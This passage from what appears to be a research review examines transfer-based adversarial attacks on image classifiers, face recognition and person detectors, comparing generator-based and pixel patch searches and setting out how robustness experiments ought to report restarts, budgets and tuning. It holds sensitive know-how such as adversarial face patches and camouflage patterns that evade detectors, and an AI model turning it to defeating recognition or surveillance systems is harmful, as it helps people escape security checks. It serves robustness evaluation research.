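The 24 by 24 patch covers 56% of the image. An unaltered picture of the target class at that size succeeded 74.5% to 80.8% of the time on the five models, far more often than the pixel search did on any unseen model. The generator search raised the average by only about 20 points, to 98.9%, so most of its success comes from showing the model an image of the target class.

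That explanation doesn't work for smaller patches. At 12 by 12, which is 14% of the image, the unaltered picture averaged 12.7%. The confined search raised this to 48.6%, compared with 26.4% for the pixel search, so confining the search produced a real gain. At 8 by 8, the advantage over the pixel search nearly disappeared.

The last column gives the results when the generator could draw on all its classes. These patches were very regular, and at 12 by 12 they succeeded on 24.6% of images on ResNet-50 and 19.5% on the unseen models, a much smaller gap than the pixel search's (79.3% and 26.4%). But they were too weak on the surrogate for the smaller gap to help, and they transferred worse than pixel patches at every size except the largest. The gain came from pictures related to the attacker's goal, since realistic pictures alone weren't enough, as with cars and faces. The comparison is imperfect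 because the search with a fixed class used Z, while the other used W+ and noise.

The clearest sign of overfitting is on ImageNet. With a 120 by 120 pixel patch, the pixel search fooled its surrogate, ResNet-101, on every image, while the generator search succeeded on 73.5% of them.

| Unseen model | Pixel search | Generated picture, no search | Generator search, target class set |
|---|---|---|---|
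| DenseNet-121 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 25.1 |

The pixel search could return any of the generator's patches, but it returned ones that worked better on ResNet-101 and almost never on other models. Even so, the unaltered picture accounts for between a third and three fifths of the generator's transfer. At 40 by 40, the generator search fooled the surrogate on only 2.0% of images, compared with 50.1% for the pixel search, and its patches transferred on at most one image in 1,000.

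### A latent search over the whole image

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to perturbations of whole images. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture into a latent code and then reconstructs it. The search starts from the original picture's code and changes it to raise the surrogate's loss. Reconstruction without the search had an average success rate of 10.2%, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the search.

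With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent attack had an average success rate of 88.7% on the eight unseen models, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best of the pixel-based attacks. (The published averages are slightly higher because they include the surrogate.) The whole advantage came from the four vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, for example, the latent attack succeeded 71.3% of the time and BFA 49.5%. On the four unseen convolutional networks, which are more similar to the surrogate, BFA did slightly better on average.

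Shaar and colleagues attribute the gain to the decoder, which turns small changes in the code into smooth, coarse changes in the picture. They argue that different architectures are all sensitive to such changes.

But the attacks probably didn't have equal budgets. The latent attack penalizes changes above 16 brightness levels instead of clipping them. The paper's average image quality, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel, which a strict limit of 16 would not allow. Removing the penalty left both the quality and the success rate almost unchanged, so the penalty did little to enforce the limit.

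The ablation also complicates the argument for smoothness. The attack smooths its latent changes every ten steps, and without this smoothing its average success rose from 89.9% to 98.2%. The rougher perturbations were also larger, so their size could explain the increase. Testing this would require comparing smooth and rough perturbations of the same size. Using a generator doesn't guarantee good transfer. DiffAttack, which searches with the help of a diffusion model, averaged only 45.9% success on the same eight models.

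### Stripes, chevrons and polygons

The search space can also be restricted without a generator. Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched for their stripes and chevrons both with free colours and with every colour kept within 4 brightness levels per channel of a colour on a fixed list.

Restricting the colours weakened the patterns in 30 of 32 comparisons. The table shows recognition accuracy averaged over all the listed stripes and chevrons, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

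| Colours | On the surrogate | On the three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| Restricted | 0.664 | 0.720 |

Without a pattern, the four models recognise about 98% of faces. Relative to that baseline, the other models lost 78% as much accuracy as the surrogate when the pattern's colours were unrestricted, and 82% as much when they were restricted. The restriction therefore reduced capacity a good deal but barely improved regularity, as we'd expect if the permitted colours were unrelated to how the models recognise faces.

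Both exceptions were stripes made on IR50. The restricted stripes were weaker on IR50 but stronger on FaceNet and TransFace. They may have overfit less, or the difference may just reflect which patterns the ten searches happened to find. In a later test with more realistic renderings on ten models, one restricted pattern also beat two of the three unrestricted ones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this to local minima in the larger space.

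The mere presence of a pattern can't explain these results as it did on CIFAR-10. Across 100 random patterns, accuracy averaged 0.997 on IR50 and 0.999 on TransFace, so adding bands to a face had almost no effect on those models. FaceNet was more fragile. Its accuracy averaged 0.844 and fell to 0.270 with one of the random patterns.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* fixes the colours completely and moves only the boundaries between them. The pattern has 256 seed points, each with a colour from a fixed palette, and every pixel takes the colour of the nearest seed. That rule would give the search no useful gradient, because moving a seed slightly leaves most pixels exactly as they were. The paper therefore mixes the colours with weights

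$$w_i(q) = \frac{e^{-\|q - s_i\|/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|q - s_k\|/\tau}},$$

where $q$ is the pixel's position, $s_i$ is a seed and $\tau = 0.001$. On a pattern one unit wide, if one of two seeds is nearer by 0.002 (half a pixel), it gets 88% of the weight. The blending is thus confined to thin lines between the polygons. The search adjusts 512 coordinates, compared with 196,608 values for a pixel patch of the same size.

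The search used one detector, YOLOv10b, and rendered images of people whose clothes carried the pattern. On YOLOv10b, average precision was 0.32 to 0.43 lower than with random polygons in the same colours, depending on the palette. The mean drop of about 0.37 across YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 is within that range, so the patterns lost little of their effect on other YOLO models.

This result shows that a very small search space can contain patterns that transfer well between related detectors. The paper doesn't establish that the restriction helped, because its tables include no pixel patch on the same clothes for comparison. The patterns also didn't generalize across palettes, since the same polygons did no better than random ones when repainted in different colors.

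### Does a latent search depend on where it starts?

GenAP starts each search from a random latent vector, and Xiao and colleagues report no restarts. Averaging their success rates over hundreds of pairs evens out lucky and unlucky starts, but we can't tell from these averages whether a failed pair would have succeeded from another vector. The starting vector probably matters a lot in Z, where 100 steps cover less than the typical distance between two starts.

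There is little direct evidence. *AdvART* (2023) shows that patches made with two other generators, BigGAN and StyleGAN, look different when the search starts from different vectors. It also reports that such searches don't always converge to a natural-looking patch. It doesn't compare how well the patches transfer.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) attacks a detector of computer-generated images by searching from random latent vectors. Of 200 searches, 164 succeeded within 50 steps. The successful vectors stayed close to their starting points and did not gather in one region. Like the 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues, this suggests many separate solutions, most of them within reach of an arbitrary start. The experiment measured success only on the detector under attack, so it does not show whether these solutions transfer equally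 well.

The chosen person's face would be a more promising starting point, since it helped the pixel search so much. *SAP-DIFF* comes close by blending the latent codes of the attacker and the chosen person. But its main results come from searches that query the attacked model, so they don't measure transfer, and its ablations don't vary the blend.

Such a start is also harder to set up than one in pixel space. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), encoding the target image alone was ineffective because the method adds back details of the original picture that the generator fails to reproduce, and these distorted the target. Subtracting the same details before encoding largely cancelled them, though some starts still needed up to 50 steps of correction. GenAP adds no such details, so it would avoid this problem. A direct test would run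 GenAP from random faces and from the chosen person's encoded face, with the same latent space and number of steps, and compare the results on unseen models.

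## What must an experiment report before its transfer result can be trusted?

When we test a model's robustness with a perturbation computed on a surrogate, a failure shows only that one search, from one starting point and with one budget, found nothing that works. A different search may still succeed. Wang and colleagues ran many attacks against the same defended models, and some of the success rates differed very widely. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an epsilon of 16.

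| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| DRA (fine-tunes the surrogate first) | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 |
| OPS (averages gradients over random changes) | 60.9 | 69.4 | 88.9 |

Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. DiffPure cleans the picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. A tester who tried only the momentum attack might have called DiffPure robust, although other perturbations within the same budget fooled it 88.9% of the time.

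The choice of surrogate can also hide a weakness in the defended model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a surrogate as similar as possible to that model, such as the same network without its defence. Later work suggests that testers should try defended surrogates too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who must use an undefended surrogate with attackers who may choose either kind. Being able to choose more than tripled the expected loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on ImageNet.

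### Ready-made patches

*ImageNet-Patch* lets testers skip the search. Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, each for a different target label, and pasted them onto 5,000 photographs with random rotations and shifts. They then tested 127 models on the resulting 50,000 images.

The test uses the same patches on every model, so a difference between two models can't arise because the search happened to find a stronger patch for one of them. It also includes random patches as a baseline, to separate the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the image. With random patches, a model's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on clean images. Optimised patches weakened that relationship, and adversarially trained models kept more of their accuracy than the overall trend predicted.

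A good score on *ImageNet-Patch* doesn't show that a model resists patches in general. The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all small and fairly old networks. The patches produced the chosen label only 25.6% of the time on AlexNet and 61.0% on SqueezeNet, and between 1.7% and 10.6% of the time on three ordinary unseen models. Better patches may well exist within the same 50 by 50 pixels, and a new search might find them. A defence could also learn to recognise ten published patches without becoming more robust to new ones.

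Pintor and colleagues describe the benchmark as a quick first check and say that attacking the model directly is more accurate. They also suggest using the patches as starting points for further optimisation. That would be a sensible next step for a tester who has the model's weights, alongside searches from other starting points.

### Why one success does not rank methods

How an attack ranks against others can depend on the experimental setting. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested more than 30 attacks, many of them with both a plain gradient search and a stronger one that adds momentum and random changes to the image and the perturbation. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of nine unseen models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an epsilon of 8. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

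| Added to the search | Plain search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.79 | 35.70 |
| SGM (more gradient through the network's shortcuts) | 72.56 | 31.97 |
| NAA (targets important intermediate features) | 70.34 | 38.04 |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 47.49 | 43.00 |

RFA is far ahead with the plain search but comes last with the stronger one, behind the attack with nothing added. Researchers who tested only the plain search would have recommended RFA.

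The choice of unseen models can also change the ranking of attacks. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. The ranking changed, and no adversarial example fooled all the models.

Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks use different amounts of computation. Li and colleagues compared each of three attacks that average many gradients per step with a simple search that used the same random changes and number of gradients. The simple search did better in all three cases, so the averaging probably explains most of the benefit that the original papers credited to other ideas.

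### What the 2026 benchmark controls

Wang and colleagues' review removes several of these differences. It fixes the images, the budget and the number of iterations (10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones). Most attacks share one surrogate, and the review tests them on eight ordinary models and five defences. It compares attacks only within categories, such as those that change the gradient or those that transform the image.

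One of its main findings is that several newer attacks do no better than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that adjusts momentum using gradients from nearby points. Excluding the surrogate, the average success rate is 48.8% for VMI-FGSM, 31.0% for AI-FGTM (2022) and 34.9% for AdaMSI-FGM (2024). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

The review recommends that future papers report how much computation their attacks use. Attacks run for the same number of iterations can need very different amounts. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, VMI-FGSM needed 200 gradients per image and the momentum attack only 10, so the comparison isn't entirely even. AI-FGTM calculates one gradient per iteration, which makes the momentum attack a fairer comparison for it than VMI-FGSM. The momentum attack averages 33.1%, still slightly better than AI-FGTM.

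The benchmark does not test whether results depend on the starting point. Its basic iterative attack begins at the unaltered image. The paper gives a single success rate in each table entry and reports no restarts, seeds or spread between runs. Some attacks, including momentum, involve no random choices, so repeating them from the same start would give the same number and would not show what happens from another start.

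Global momentum initialisation comes closest to such a test, but it changes the starting momentum, not the starting image. It raises the average from 33.1% to 40.1%, though some of that gain may come from the extra iterations.

Li and colleagues compared starting from the original image with starting from a random point, using ten surrogates. Transfer was similar, and usually slightly worse from the random start. This is useful evidence for small perturbations of whole images, but an average can hide large differences between individual starts.

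### Tuning on the test models

Selection leakage occurs when researchers choose a setting by its results on the same models they later use for the final test. Xiao and colleagues, for example, chose an epsilon of 40 because it gave the best transfer to FaceNet and CosFace on 200 LFW pairs. They then used it in their main impersonation results, which include success on those two models.

Those results no longer estimate what an attacker could achieve without consulting the two models. Part of the problem is noise. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 25% and we test each on a separate sample of 200 pairs, the highest measurement will be about 4.7 points too high on average. The bias in the epsilon test is probably smaller, because results for different values of epsilon on the same pairs would tend to rise and fall together.

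Testing the chosen setting on new photographs would remove this bias but not the leakage. An epsilon of 40 may really suit FaceNet and CosFace, but an attacker who had never tried those models couldn't know that.

The leakage may have helped both Xiao and colleagues' generator method and the baseline, pixel search, so it doesn't necessarily favour their own method. Tuning epsilon helped the pixel search, but the version of the generator method in their main results also had the best or joint best transfer to FaceNet and CosFace in their ablation. We can't tell how much either method benefited. The results with ArcFace as the unseen model are cleaner, since transfer to ArcFace played no part in the choice of epsilon.

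The remedy is to tune on some models and run the final test on others. Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on 500 images and ten models, then tested them on other images and 15 additional models. Most conclusions held, but the attack that came second on the tuning models came first on the new ones. The gap on the tuning models had been small, with the best attack leaving an average accuracy of 18.61% and the runner-up 18.81%.

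Even with three face models, an experimenter could make patches on ArcFace, choose epsilon by transfer to FaceNet and report only the result on CosFace, then repeat the experiment with the models' roles swapped.

### Ten restarts, two reported figures

Choosing the best restart can cause the same problem. In this invented example, we run a patch search ten times from different random starts. All ten patches fool the surrogate on every image, so we compare them by surrogate loss. Models A and B are unseen, and the last two columns give success rates in per cent.

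| Restart | Surrogate loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 24 | 27 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 19 | 22 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 26 | 30 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 38 | 29 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 22 | 24 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 28 | 33 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 25 | 21 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 33 | 28 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 24 | 31 |

If we pick the patch with the highest surrogate loss, we choose restart 4 and report 26% on model A. If we pick the patch that does best on model A, we choose restart 5 and report 38%. The search is the same in both cases, but the reported figures differ by 12 points.

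The average on model A is 27%, so a rival method that scored 30% in a single run would look better than ours if we published the average and worse if we published restart 5's score. If we use model A to choose the patch and model B to test it, we report 29%, and most of restart 5's advantage disappears.

The 38% is still a correct measurement. A tester who wants to know how much damage a patch can do to model A should look for the worst case and report the highest rate found. But that rate can't describe how well an attacker without access to model A would do. The experimenters must report how they chose the patch and how many restarts they chose it from.

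### Separating the start from the budget

To compare starting points, an experimenter should clip every search to the same fixed box, whatever image it starts from. If epsilon is below 255, each starting image must lie inside that box, or the first clip will change the image.

An experiment that compares budgets should nest the boxes around one image and use the same set of starts for every search, drawn from the smallest box. If we drew new random starts from each box, a larger budget would also put the typical start further from the original image, and we couldn't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the starting distance.

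The step size also needs care. Many attacks set it to the budget divided by the number of iterations, so doubling the budget also doubles the step. Wang and colleagues, for example, divide 16 by 10. With a fixed step of 1 and at least 255 iterations, a pixel could reach any value allowed under any of the budgets.

Each combination of start and budget needs several runs with different seeds, and the paper should report their spread as well as their average. On model A in the invented example, the standard deviation between restarts is 5.6 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.8 points. If a second method varied as much, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so ten runs of each would not be enough to establish a three-point advantage. Using more test images wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't reduce the variation between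 searches.

The experimenter should record the surrogate loss as well as the success rate for every run, because the test for a missed optimum depends on the loss. They should measure that loss without the random transformations used during the search.

An experiment should also measure transfer at regular intervals, not only at the end. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that the momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step. To compare attacks at their best, it chooses each image's stopping step by the success rate on all the other images. An image's own result therefore doesn't affect its stopping step, but the success rates come from the target model, so the choice still leaks information about that model. The experiment could instead choose the step by success rates on tuning models.

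The experiment should also report results without optimisation. For a patch, these should include the starting image pasted in place, as in the face experiments, and a plain or random patch of the same size. The experiment should also report the error rate on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all the gradient-based attacks had success rates between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained model, probably because this model misclassifies many of the images without any attack, but the table has no row for clean images. Filtering out misclassified images beforehand, as Xie and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

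For whole images, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses untargeted attacks with an epsilon of 4 as its main test and adds targeted attacks at 16. It advises against relying on targeted attacks at 4, because most succeed almost 0% of the time and so can't be told apart. A single budget can be too easy or too hard, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve of success rate against budget. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, likewise argue that success rate alone is not a sound measure of transfer and that perturbation size should be central to the evaluation.

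Finally, the test should give the unseen model each image in the form it would normally receive. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them, because some papers use fractional pixel values that an image file can't store. Li and colleagues found that restoring the unseen models' usual resizing and cropping raised their average accuracy under a basic attack from 86.16% to 87.79%, which is a small change but larger than the gap between many competing attacks.
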